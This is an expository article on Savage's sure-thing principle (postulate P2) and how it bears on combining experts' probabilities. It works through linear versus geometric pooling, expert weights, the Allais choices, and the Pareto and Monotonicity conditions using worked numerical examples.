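# Savage's sure-thing principle in belief aggregation: why it leads to weighted averages of expert opinion, and whether a group should accept it

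## Acts, experts and ways of combining their probabilities

The sure-thing principle is a rule for choice under uncertainty from the statistician Leonard J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Roughly, a person who would prefer one option to another if some event occurs, and would also prefer it if the event does not occur, should prefer it without knowing whether the event occurs. Savage's postulate P2 is the formal version. Belief aggregation, or opinion pooling, is the problem of acting on the combined opinions of several experts who give different probabilities to the same possibilities. It can be proved that if a group's preferences satisfy P2, and the group also respects its experts' unanimous evaluations in two particular ways, then it must choose as if its probabilities were a weighted average of theirs, with weights that do not depend on what the experts think.

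Suppose a committee must decide today whether to hold Saturday's concert in a park or a hall. The hall brings in $100,000 whatever the weather. The park brings in more on a dry day, a little less than that in light rain, and nothing in heavy rain, because the concert would have to stop. The committee consults two forecasters, Rodrigo and Stefan. Both put the chance of a dry day at one half. Rodrigo thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and Stefan thinks the reverse.

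| | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park (takings, thousands of dollars) | 0 | 117 | 140 |
| Hall (takings, thousands of dollars) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rodrigo's probabilities | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Stefan's probabilities | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A *state* is one complete way the world might be, as far as the decision is concerned. This problem has three. An *event* is a set of states, so "rain" is the event that contains heavy rain and light rain. An *act* is an option, described by its payoff in each state. The park is the act (0, 117, 140) and the hall is the act (100, 100, 100). *Utility* measures how much the committee values each payoff. To keep the arithmetic easy, it is set equal to the takings in thousands of dollars. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by that state's probability. The park's expected utility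 is 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 117 + 1/2 × 140 = 109 by Rodrigo's probabilities and 89.5 by Stefan's. The hall's is 100 by either, so the park is better by Rodrigo's probabilities and the hall is better by Stefan's.

A forecaster's *conditional probability* of F given E is the probability the forecaster would give F after learning that E has occurred. It equals the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of E. Rodrigo's probability of heavy rain given rain is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, and Stefan's is 2/3. If the committee learned that it would rain, the park would be worth 78 by Rodrigo's probabilities and 39 by Stefan's, and both would recommend the hall. If it learned that Saturday would be dry, both would recommend the park. They recommend different venues only because the committee has to decide before it knows whether it will rain, and because they disagree about how bad the park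 would be in the rain.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish a consensus, which every member takes on as a personal opinion, from a compromise, which members adopt only when they act for the group. The committee needs only a compromise about Saturday to book a venue, so it does not have to change either forecaster's mind.

### From a list of opinions to a ranking of acts

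The committee could toss a coin for one concert, but a group that expects many such decisions will want a rule. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) set up the problem this way in *Groupthink*, where the board of an imaginary company is considering whether to build a factory that will earn 10 thousand dollars if it succeeds and lose 11 thousand if it fails. Half the board gives success a probability of 2/3 and expects a gain of 3 thousand. The other half gives it 1/3 and expects a loss of 4 thousand. All the members want to maximize expected profit, and they know that more gambles like this one are coming, so they look for a procedure that would work for any probabilities they might come to hold.

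A *profile* is a list of probability measures, one for each expert. Rodrigo's and Stefan's rows in the table make up one profile, and if Stefan changed his probabilities, the profile would be different. In much of the literature, a rule turns each profile into a single probability measure for the group. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, defines an *aggregation rule* more generally, as a function that gives a group preference over all acts for every profile. This definition doesn't require the group to have a probability measure. The preference must be complete and transitive, it must rank one act at least as high as another if the first pays at least as well in every state, and it must be continuous, so that tiny changes in payoffs never cause abrupt changes in the ranking. (Yang also lets payoffs be lotteries with known odds, which makes it possible to mix two acts, and assumes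 at least three states.) For each act there is then some sure payoff that the group finds exactly as good, and the utility of that payoff serves as the group's value for the act.

A rule can rank every act even though no such probability exists. Suppose the committee values each act at the lower of the two forecasters' expected utilities. It then values the park at 89.5 and books the hall. Now consider a bet that pays 60 if there is heavy rain and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth 10 to Rodrigo and 20 to Stefan, so the committee values it at 10. It likewise values the same bet on light rain at 10 and on a dry day at 30. If these three values came from a single probability measure, they would sum to 60, because exactly one of the three states will occur, but they sum to 50.

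This generality matters because P2 is a condition on preferences: the ranking of two acts must not depend on their outcomes in states where both have the same outcome. If a rule were defined as giving the group a probability measure with which to maximise expected utility, it would satisfy P2 automatically, and we could not examine what P2 contributes. Under Yang's definition, a rule that yields a probability is a special case and has to be justified by an argument. *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion*, an older management science paper, also starts from the ranking. It considers an executive who must rank the possible actions after hearing from disinterested consultants who differ only about the facts. Under certain assumptions, the ranking implies an underlying consensus about the facts.

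The group's utility stays fixed throughout. Rodrigo and Stefan may disagree about the weather, but neither affects how much the group values 117 thousand dollars. In Yang's framework, each expert in effect suggests that the group maximise its own utility under that expert's probabilities. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, similarly assume that everyone shares the same tastes and attitude to risk. They do so partly to isolate the combining of beliefs, and partly because a theorem by Philippe Mongin raises difficulties for groups whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes.

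A second assumption is that the profile records what the experts really think. In one of Chambers and colleagues' examples, two people with a common interest report probabilities for one of two states, and society averages the reports and invests accordingly. If their true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, then in equilibrium the first reports 0.2 and the second reports 1, because each wants to move the average towards their own probability. The resulting average is 0.6. A group that announces its rule in advance may therefore get strategic answers, even from experts who want only the best outcome for it. But the group must first decide which rule to use on honest opinions, which is already a hard question.

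### Linear and geometric pooling

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average. Give each expert i a weight wᵢ, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. The group's probability for any event A is then

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

With equal weights, the pool of Rodrigo's and Stefan's opinions gives heavy rain a probability of (1/6 + 1/3)/2 = 1/4, light rain 1/4 and a dry day 1/2. The park's expected utility is 1/4 × 117 + 1/2 × 140 = 99.25, slightly less than the hall's, so the committee chooses the hall.

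*Geometric pooling* multiplies where linear pooling adds. For each state s, the group's probability is

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where the weights again sum to one and c is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the states sum to one. The probability of an event is the sum over its states. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, work through this same pair of forecasts. With equal weights, heavy rain gets the square root of 1/6 × 1/3, about 0.236, and so does light rain, while a dry day gets 0.5. These add up to only 0.971. Rescaling brings them to about 0.243, 0.243 and 0.515.

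Both forecasters gave a dry day a probability of one half, but geometric pooling raises it. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is always smaller than their ordinary average, so the states on which the forecasters disagree lose probability, and rescaling moves part of that loss to the state on which they agree. As Elkin and Pettigrew point out, the result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the committee had asked only about "rain" and "dry", both forecasters would have given one half to each, and geometric pooling would have left those probabilities unchanged. Linear pooling always preserves probabilities on which the forecasters agree, and its results don't depend on how the possibilities are divided. For the concert, the difference between the methods changes the decision. Under the geometric pool the park is worth about 100.45, and the committee should book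 it.

Geometric pooling also has difficulty with zero probabilities. If any expert with positive weight gives a state probability zero, the product for that state is zero, however likely the others think it. If every state gets a zero from at least one such expert, all the products are zero and can't be rescaled into probabilities. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for experts who give every state a positive probability. This doesn't settle which formula is better, because geometric pooling also handles new information in an attractive way, and many people have preferred it for that reason.

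### Where the weights come from

Dietrich and List trace linear pooling to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, "or even Laplace". Stone called the method the opinion pool and offered it as an alternative to a rule that Savage had suggested for groups. He had in mind a group much like the concert committee, whose members agree on a utility function but have conflicting probabilities. Stone's formula leaves the choice of weights open, though equal weights make the method democratic.

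The weights matter. If Rodrigo has weight w and Stefan has weight 1 − w, the park is worth 89.5 + 19.5w, which is more than 100 when w is above 7/13, or about 0.54. A committee that trusts Rodrigo only slightly more than Stefan should go to the park.

In 1974 another statistician, Morris DeGroot, described how a group might arrive at its weights by itself. In his model, as described in *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022), each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, always using the same weights. Suppose Rodrigo gives 3/4 of the weight to himself and 1/4 to Stefan, while Stefan splits the weight evenly. After one round, Rodrigo's probability of heavy rain rises from 1/6 to about 0.21 and Stefan's falls from 1/3 to 0.25. If they carry on, both approach 2/9. This is the linear pool with weight 2/3 on Rodrigo and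 1/3 on Stefan, and with those weights the park is worth 102.5.

But the same question then arises about the weights the two forecasters give each other. A lecturer at the University of Washington asks why people in the model should give others any weight at all, why they should keep averaging after the first round, and why the weights should stay constant as they do. The last question is perhaps the hardest to answer, because Rodrigo might reasonably change how much he trusts Stefan after seeing Stefan's forecast move towards his own.

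Others set the weights from outside. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists several ways to do it. The decision maker can choose the weights by judgement, or rank the experts and make the weights proportional to rank, which for two forecasters again means 2/3 and 1/3. The most elaborate method is the risk analyst Roger Cooke's "classical model", where experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst can check. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), an expert's weight is proportional to the product of two scores, one for calibration (how well the stated probabilities match what turned out to be true) and one for how informative the answers were. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the test questions.

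Those methods treat a weight as a measure of competence. Dietrich and List note that someone who cares more about fair representation would want equal weights even when some experts are better than others. The concert committee might therefore need unequal weights on one view and equal weights on the other. Genest and McConway (1990) reviewed rival interpretations of the weights in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, and Romeijn (2024) added another in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*. Romeijn treats linear pooling as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain modelling assumptions, the weights then correspond to "truth-conduciveness", a notion from Condorcet's jury theorem about how reliably individual judgements point to the truth. These proposals are ways to choose weights once a group has decided to average. The group needs a separate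 argument to settle whether it should average at all, and whether it should use the same weights for every profile.

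## What P2 says

Savage (1972) introduces the sure-thing principle in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, with the example of a businessman considering buying a piece of property. The next presidential election seems relevant, so the businessman asks whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and decides that he would. He decides that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing who will win. Apart from the assumption that preferences form an ordering, Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

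Savage still did not adopt the principle as a postulate. The businessman reasons about what he would prefer if he *knew* something, but Savage wanted preference between acts to be the only basic notion in his theory, because people can show such preferences by choosing. A postulate about knowledge would have introduced undefined terms and required more postulates for them. So he looked for a condition on ordinary preferences that would capture the same idea.

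### A condition on acts

For any acts f and g and any event E, let fEg be the act that pays what f pays if E occurs and what g pays otherwise. If f is the park, g is the hall and E is rain, then fEg is the act (0, 117, 100). No venue offers exactly those takings, but the committee can still ask how good they would be. Write f ≽ g for "f is at least as good as g". P2 is then the following condition:

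For all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E, fEh ≽ gEh exactly when fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

The acts fEh and gEh can differ only if E occurs, since otherwise both pay what h pays. Replacing h with h′ changes both of them in the same way, and under P2 this never changes their ranking. In the concert problem, the replacement might raise the takings on a dry day from 100 to 140:

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
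|---|---|---|---|
| Park if it rains, 100 if dry | 0 | 117 | 100 |
| Hall if it rains, 100 if dry | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Park if it rains, 140 if dry | 0 | 117 | 140 |
| Hall if it rains, 140 if dry | 100 | 100 | 140 |

If the committee ranks the second row above the first, P2 requires it to rank the fourth above the third. Anyone who maximizes expected utility will meet this requirement. The four rows are worth 89, 100, 109 and 120 by Rodrigo's probabilities, and the gap is 11 in both pairs because a dry day adds the same amount to both rows in a pair.

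### Preference given an event

Savage wanted to say, in terms of acts, what it means to prefer f to g if one knew that E would occur. He thought that, on any reasonable reading, the outcomes outside E should not matter. We can therefore give f and g the same outcomes outside E, those of some act h, and see how the person ranks the altered acts, fEh and gEh. On this definition, f is at least as good as g *given E* when fEh ≽ gEh.

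The definition uses an arbitrary act h, and a different h might give a different result. P2 is the assumption that the choice of h does not affect the result. With P2, there is a single complete and transitive ranking of acts given each event.

Savage also checked that this fits decisions people make after learning something. If the committee could wait until it knew whether Saturday would be wet, it would have four possible plans. By Rodrigo's probabilities, choosing the park either way is worth 109, and choosing the hall either way is worth 100. Choosing the hall if it rains and the park if it is dry is worth 120, and choosing the park if it rains and the hall if it is dry is worth 89. Savage proved that under P2 the best plan uses, for each event, an act that is best given that event, so the committee can work out what to do in the rain without first deciding what to do if it is dry.

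The businessman's reasoning now follows in two steps. Suppose f is at least as good as g given E, and also given not-E.

1. The acts f and gEf agree outside E, where both pay what f pays. Since f is at least as good as g given E, f ≽ gEf.
2. The acts gEf and g agree on E, where both pay what g pays. Since f is at least as good as g given not-E, gEf ≽ g.

By transitivity, f ≽ g. If E is a Republican win, the middle act is to buy only if the Democrat wins. Buying regardless of who wins is at least as good as this middle act, which is at least as good as not buying. Savage repeated this step to extend the result to any finite number of events that together cover all the possibilities.

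### Why the informal principle is weaker

The derivation does not work in reverse. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, writes the informal principle in Savage's own terms. He counts f as at least as good as g given E when fEh ≽ gEh for *every* act h. The principle is then that if f is at least as good as g both given E and given not-E, f ≽ g. The definition makes sense even for someone who violates P2. But if the ranking of fEh and gEh depends on h, it may be that neither act is at least as good as the other given E, in which case the principle does not apply.

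Liu's counterexample needs only two events and two payoffs. Suppose that one of two colleagues, Ana or Ben, will meet a traveller at the airport. The traveller likes them equally but wants to know now whom to look for, so she prefers either colleague for certain to any arrangement in which who comes depends on the weather.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement 1 | Ana | Ana |
| Arrangement 2 | Ben | Ana |
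| Arrangement 3 | Ana | Ben |
| Arrangement 4 | Ben | Ben |

Arrangements 1 and 2 differ only in who comes if it rains, and she prefers 1, so in that comparison she would rather have Ana in the rain. Arrangements 3 and 4 also differ only in who comes if it rains, but she prefers 4, so in that comparison she would rather have Ben. This breaks P2 but not the informal principle. Whom she wants in the rain depends on who comes if it is dry, so neither colleague is at least as good as the other given rain, and the same holds given no rain. Any two different arrangements have different colleagues coming in at least one of these events, so the principle never applies to them.

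Unlike the informal principle, P2 therefore requires that, for every event, the person have a ranking of acts given that event which doesn't depend on the payoffs outside it. Economists call this separability. Savage's businessman has such a ranking from the start, since he knows what he wants under a Republican and what he wants under a Democrat. The story makes it very plausible that he should combine the two answers as he does, but it gives no reason to think that everyone must have such answers, so finding it convincing isn't yet a reason to accept P2.

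In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show where the gap comes from. They consider a version of case-by-case reasoning in which a single h is enough to test what the person prefers given an event. For complete and transitive preferences, this version is equivalent to P2. To see why it implies P2, suppose fEh ≽ gEh, and compare fEh′ with gEh′. On E, the test with h favours fEh′, and outside E the two acts are the same. This version therefore gives fEh′ ≽ gEh′, as P2 requires. So whether the businessman's reasoning amounts to P2 depends on how much evidence we demand before saying that someone would prefer f if they knew that E would occur.

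There is a third reading, on which f is at least as good as g given E if switching from f to g on E alone would be no improvement. The sure-thing principle then becomes a condition known as decomposability: if f ≽ gEf and f ≽ fEg, then f ≽ g. *Decomposable Choice under Uncertainty*, which proposed this kind of condition in 2000, argues that one can break decision problems into parts and reassemble them without Savage's "full separability". Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, give an example (this is Jingni Yang, not the Yang who studies aggregation rules). An investor is choosing between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor before an election. From best to worst, she ranks her plans as follows:

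1. the wind farm whoever wins;
2. the reactor if the Republican wins, otherwise the wind farm;
3. the reactor whoever wins;
4. the wind farm if the Republican wins, otherwise the reactor.

If she would get the wind farm under a Democrat, she wants it under a Republican too. If she would get the reactor under a Democrat, she wants the reactor under a Republican. These preferences violate P2. They don't violate decomposability, because the plan she ranks first is the only one she couldn't improve by changing her choice for one election result.

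### Dominance and independence

Savage used the sure-thing principle to motivate both P2 and a dominance condition, which are easy to confuse. *Statewise dominance*, which Yang builds into the definition of an aggregation rule, requires that f ≽ g if f pays at least as well as g in every state. It doesn't rank the park against the hall in the rain, since the park pays less in heavy rain and more in light rain. P2 doesn't rank them either, but it requires the committee to rank them the same way whatever a dry day would bring in.

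A person can satisfy P2 and violate dominance. In Savage's example, someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if the picnic turned out not to be near water. Suppose the two locations are equally likely, the suit is worth 10 near water and nothing elsewhere, and the racket is worth 1 near water and 4 elsewhere. If we treat owning each item as a payoff, the suit (worth 5 overall) is a better payoff than the racket (worth 2.5). By dominance, having the suit in both places should then be at least as good as having the suit near water and the racket elsewhere. But the first act is worth 5 and the second is worth 7. P2 still holds, because each act's value is a sum of separate contributions from the two places. Savage answered that owning a suit is not really a payoff, and that the payoffs are things like "a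 refreshing swim with friends".

A committee can also satisfy dominance and violate P2. If it values every act at the lower of its two forecasters' expected utilities, it always satisfies dominance, but it can violate P2 by making the choices that Daniel Ellsberg made famous.

The *independence axiom* concerns lotteries, which give payoffs with known probabilities. If lottery L is at least as good as lottery M, then a 30% chance of L and a 70% chance of some third lottery N must be at least as good as a 30% chance of M and a 70% chance of N, and likewise for any other percentages. As with P2, the component that both options share must not affect the comparison. But P2 refers only to events and doesn't assume their probabilities are given, so Savage could use it to derive a person's probabilities from their preferences.

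The two conditions are still closely connected. Savage's full set of postulates implies those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose utility theory covers choices between lotteries. Savage reported that at least one serious critic had thought their postulates gratuitous but changed his mind when he learned that parts of the system could be derived from the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann note that in frameworks like Yang's, where acts result in lotteries, independence together with a complete and transitive ordering implies P2. The converse is false, because P2 does not restrict how a person ranks the lotteries themselves.

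### What P2 contributes to Savage's theorem

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates ranks acts by expected utility, for some utility function and exactly one probability measure. He inferred the probabilities from bets rather than assuming them. Suppose a man is holding a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer him a dollar if the one he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

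For such comparisons to behave like probabilities, adding the same event to both sides must leave them unchanged. That is, if D overlaps neither B nor C, then B is at least as probable as C exactly when "B or D" is at least as probable as "C or D". This follows from P2. A bet on B and a bet on C both pay nothing if D occurs. Changing both to pay the prize if D occurs turns them into bets on "B or D" and "C or D", and by P2 their ranking stays the same. Savage described this change as offering a consolation prize, which should not affect the person's guess.

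The other postulates do different jobs:

- P1 makes preferences complete and transitive.
- P3 makes the ranking of payoffs the same given any event that the person does not regard as virtually impossible.
- P4 makes the choice of which event to bet on independent of the prize, so that the man with the eggs doesn't change his guess when the dollar becomes a penny.
- P5 rules out indifference between all payoffs.
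- P6 is a continuity condition. If f is strictly better than g, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events so small that replacing either act's payoffs on any one of them with a given payoff does not overturn the preference.
- P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many different payoffs.

The first five postulates rank events by likelihood, but P6 is needed to assign them numerical probabilities. P6 can't hold in a problem with only three states, like the concert. Yang's framework avoids this limit by letting payoffs be lotteries. Baccelli and Hartmann also found that, given P2, a much weaker condition can replace P3 for acts with finitely many payoffs. The main part of that condition is that f ≽ g whenever the worst payoff of f is at least as good as the best payoff of g.

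### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to P2 goes back to a lunch break at a Paris symposium in May 1952. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe how the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices between gambles, and how his answers contradicted his own theory. Savage later set the gambles out as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets. The prizes here are in thousands of dollars:

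| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Gamble 3 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune for a small chance of a larger one. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because Gamble 4's prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is nearly the same (10% against 11%). Savage initially had the same preferences.

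Let E be the event that one of tickets 1 to 11 wins. On E, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 pays the same as Gamble 2. Outside E, Gambles 1 and 2 both pay 500, and Gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing. The two choices therefore differ only in the common payoff outside E, so P2 requires people who prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 to prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. No utility function fits the common pattern of preferring Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, because preferring Gamble 1 means that 11 × u(500) is greater than u(0) + 10 × u(2,500), and preferring Gamble 4 means that it is smaller. The pattern is consistent with statewise dominance, since in each pair one gamble pays more on ticket 1 and the other pays more on tickets 2 to 11.

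But Allais described the gambles only by their odds, and Dietrich and colleagues point out that the same odds can be assigned to states in more than one way. Gamble 4 could have paid out on tickets 12 to 21 instead of 2 to 11. Its odds would be the same, but the two choices would no longer match in the way P2 requires, so the common pattern would not directly violate P2. To show a violation, one would also have to assume that the person cares only about the odds and not about which tickets win. The independence axiom applies to the odds, so the pattern violates it however one assigns the tickets.

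### Savage's defence and the main objection

Savage defended P2 by using the table to revise his own choices. If one of tickets 12 to 100 wins, it makes no difference which gamble he has chosen, so he should consider only tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, both choices depend on whether he prefers a gift of $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, though he still felt drawn to Gamble 4. He thought he had corrected an error, like a man who orders a $93.85 radio with a new car because it adds so little to the price, then realizes he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

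Dietrich and colleagues find the reasoning coherent and think it shows how someone could come to satisfy P2 by reflection. But it is less clear that Savage's first answer was an error. The difference between 10% and 11% looks trivial when people see Allais's odds, but when Savage lays out the tickets, they compare a 1-in-100 risk of winning nothing with no risk at all, and the difference looks large. Savage does not explain why the second comparison is the right one. He could also have satisfied P2 by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1.

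The experimental evidence is mixed. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, compared people's choices in standard presentations of several problems with their choices when the presentation directed them to the states where their decision mattered. The differences accounted for a large part of the classic anomalies, including Ellsberg's. This gives Savage some support, since it suggests that many people break the principle because they haven't worked through the cases. But the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in a small experiment published in 1974 that used hypothetical choices, found that people kept violating the principle even after seeing the argument for it.

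Some choices violate even the informal principle. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* describes people who would accept an option if they knew an event had occurred, and also if they knew it had not, but who turn it down when they don't know. Their reasons for accepting differ between the two cases, so they may have no clear reason to accept until they know which case they are in. The businessman might buy under a Republican because he expects lower taxes, and under a Democrat because he expects a new railway, yet hesitate before the election. This is much harder to defend than the Allais pattern, because the person has the same definite preference in both cases.

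The main objection to P2 is that payoffs in different states can matter together. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed $500,000, and may feel terrible about it. Someone who takes Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 would also have won $500,000 with the other gamble, but gave up only an 11% chance of it, and may mind much less. On this view, the answer to Savage's question about giving up the gift depends on what the other 89 tickets pay.

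A defender of P2 can reply that the regret is part of the payoff. "Nothing, after giving up a certain fortune" is then a different payoff from "nothing", so the two choices no longer match on tickets 1 to 11, and the common pattern is consistent with P2. But if we may always redescribe payoffs in this way, P2 rules out very little. Savage recognized this problem and discussed a pilot who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. The theory can accommodate the pilot if he needs to prove his courage to his colleagues or himself. Savage thought that some such reinterpretations are reasonable and others are so strained that they make the theory a tautology, with no sharp line between them. He also accepted that anyone who still held the Allais preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle.

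## What P2 leaves open without the two unanimity conditions

A committee could accept all of Savage's arguments for P2 and still ignore its forecasters. Suppose it always assigns heavy rain, light rain and dry weather a probability of 1/3 each, whatever Rodrigo and Stefan report, and then maximizes expected utility. Its preferences will always satisfy P2, because P2 restricts how the group's preferences relate to one another, but not how they relate to anyone's opinion. In the argument for linear pooling, two further conditions, which Yang calls Pareto and Monotonicity, connect the group's preferences to its members' opinions.

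### The two conditions

EUᵢ(f) is the expected utility of act f under expert i's probabilities, and U(f) is the group's value for f. A prime marks the same quantities under a second profile.

- *Pareto condition*: for every profile and all acts f and g, if EUᵢ(f) ≥ EUᵢ(g) for every expert i, then U(f) ≥ U(g).
- *Monotonicity*: for every act f and any two profiles, if EUᵢ′(f) ≥ EUᵢ(f) for every expert i, then U′(f) ≥ U(f).

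The Pareto condition compares two acts under one profile. The park is worth 109 by Rodrigo's probabilities and 89.5 by Stefan's, so both prefer the park to a school gym that brings in 85 for certain. The committee must therefore rank the park at least as high as the gym. The condition doesn't determine how the committee ranks the park against the hall, because the forecasters disagree about that.

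Monotonicity concerns the value of one act under two profiles. If Stefan came to share Rodrigo's forecast, the park's value would rise from 89.5 to 109 by Stefan's probabilities and stay the same by Rodrigo's. Monotonicity then requires that the committee not value the park less than it did before. If the park's value rose by one forecaster's probabilities and fell by the other's, Monotonicity would require nothing.

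Yang points out that this can be stated in terms of preferences, without comparing amounts of utility. An expert values f at least as highly as before if there is some sure payoff such that the payoff was at least as good as f under the old probabilities, and f is at least as good as the payoff under the new ones. For Stefan, a sure 100 is such a payoff.

If no expert's value for an act changes, Monotonicity applies in both directions, so the group's value can't change either. Suppose Rodrigo decides that light rain is impossible, and gives heavy rain a probability of 31/140 and a dry day 109/140. The park is still worth 109 by his probabilities, so the committee must value it as it did before, even if it finds the new forecast odd. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, uses this consequence as a separate condition, which he calls "weak independence".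 He thinks it natural for a rule to depend only on how the experts evaluate the act in question.

### P2 without the Pareto condition

A group that maximizes expected utility under a geometric pool satisfies P2, but it can still overrule experts who all agree. Take two experts who both give state 1 a probability of one half but disagree about the other two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
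|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

For the last row, the square roots of the products are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which rescale to the probabilities shown. If the group can choose between a bet that pays 1 in state 1 and a sure payment of 0.52, it values the bet at about 0.556 and takes it, even though both experts value the bet at 0.5 and prefer the sure payment.

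Linear pooling can't produce this result. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, when everyone shares a utility function, an act's expected utility under a weighted average of the experts' probabilities equals the same weighted average of the expected utilities the experts assign to it. So if every expert assigns f at least as high an expected utility as g, f's expected utility is also at least as high as g's under the averaged probabilities. Whatever the weights, averaging the experts' shared 0.5 gives 0.5, not 5/9.

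Someone who favours geometric pooling might reply that the experts agree about very little here. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) keeps a much weaker version of the Pareto condition, which applies only when all the experts assign the same probability to every event. Geometric pooling satisfies this version because the geometric pool of identical measures is that same measure. Dietrich shows that it is the only method that satisfies this version, continuity, and a requirement that the group revise its beliefs by conditioning on what everyone has learned. So the example counts against geometric pooling only if the group should respect the experts' agreement about a single bet when they disagree about other things, which some people doubt.

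Geometric pooling also violates Monotonicity. If both experts changed their probabilities to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), each would still value the bet at 0.5, but the group's value would fall from 5/9 to 0.5. To see what the Pareto condition adds on its own, we need a rule that satisfies both P2 and Monotonicity.

Suppose the concert committee owns an almanac that gives a dry Saturday a probability of 1/2. The committee averages the two forecasts, then averages the result with the almanac, whose figures never change. It maximizes expected utility, so P2 holds. If both forecasters come to value an act more highly, so does the committee, so Monotonicity holds. Now suppose both forecasters are certain of a dry day, and the committee must choose between a bet that pays 100 if it is dry and a sure 80. Both forecasters prefer the bet. The committee gives a dry day a probability of 3/4, so it values the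 bet at 75 and takes the sure 80.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) shows that rules like this are close to the only alternative. If beliefs are expressed as probability densities, and the pooled probability of each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, the rule must be a "generalized" linear pool. This is a weighted average of the experts' opinions that may also include one fixed outside opinion.

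Consulting an almanac is not obviously wrong. If the committee counted the almanac as a third expert, the violation would disappear, because the three experts would not all prefer the bet. The Pareto condition therefore assumes that the list of experts is complete and that the group has no opinion of its own to weigh against theirs.

### P2 and the Pareto condition without Monotonicity

P2 and the Pareto condition each apply to one profile at a time, so a group can satisfy both by averaging its experts' probabilities in every profile, even if its weights differ between profiles.

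Imagine a clinic with two doctors and a patient who has one of two bacterial infections (states 1 and 2) or a virus (state 3). Doctor 1 is a specialist in bacteria. The clinic gives doctor 1 a weight of 3/4 if both doctors rule out a virus and 1/2 otherwise, and doctor 2 gets the rest. Doctor 1 is certain that the patient has the first infection. Compare what happens if doctor 2 is certain of the second infection with what happens if doctor 2 is certain of the virus:

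| | Doctor 2 certain of state 2 | Doctor 2 certain of state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on doctor 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Clinic's probabilities | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| Value to doctor 1 of a bet on state 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value to doctor 2 of a bet on state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to the clinic of a bet on state 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose the bet is a drug worth 1 if the patient has the first infection and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a general treatment worth 0.6 in every state. The clinic gives the drug under the first profile and the general treatment under the second, though neither doctor's value for either option has changed. Doctor 2 thinks the drug is useless under both profiles and changes only their view of what the patient has instead. Monotonicity would require the clinic to value the drug equally under both profiles.

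The problem remains even if doctor 1's weight changes smoothly with doctor 2's opinion. The clinic could set that weight at 3/4 minus a quarter of doctor 2's probability for the virus, and the two profiles in the table would still get weights of 3/4 and 1/2.

The clinic also has a sensible reason to trust the specialist more on questions in the specialist's field, but monotonicity still rules out its policy. Monotonicity is therefore stronger than its description as respect for unanimity might suggest, because it stops a group from using what the experts say about other possibilities to decide how much to trust them about a given one.

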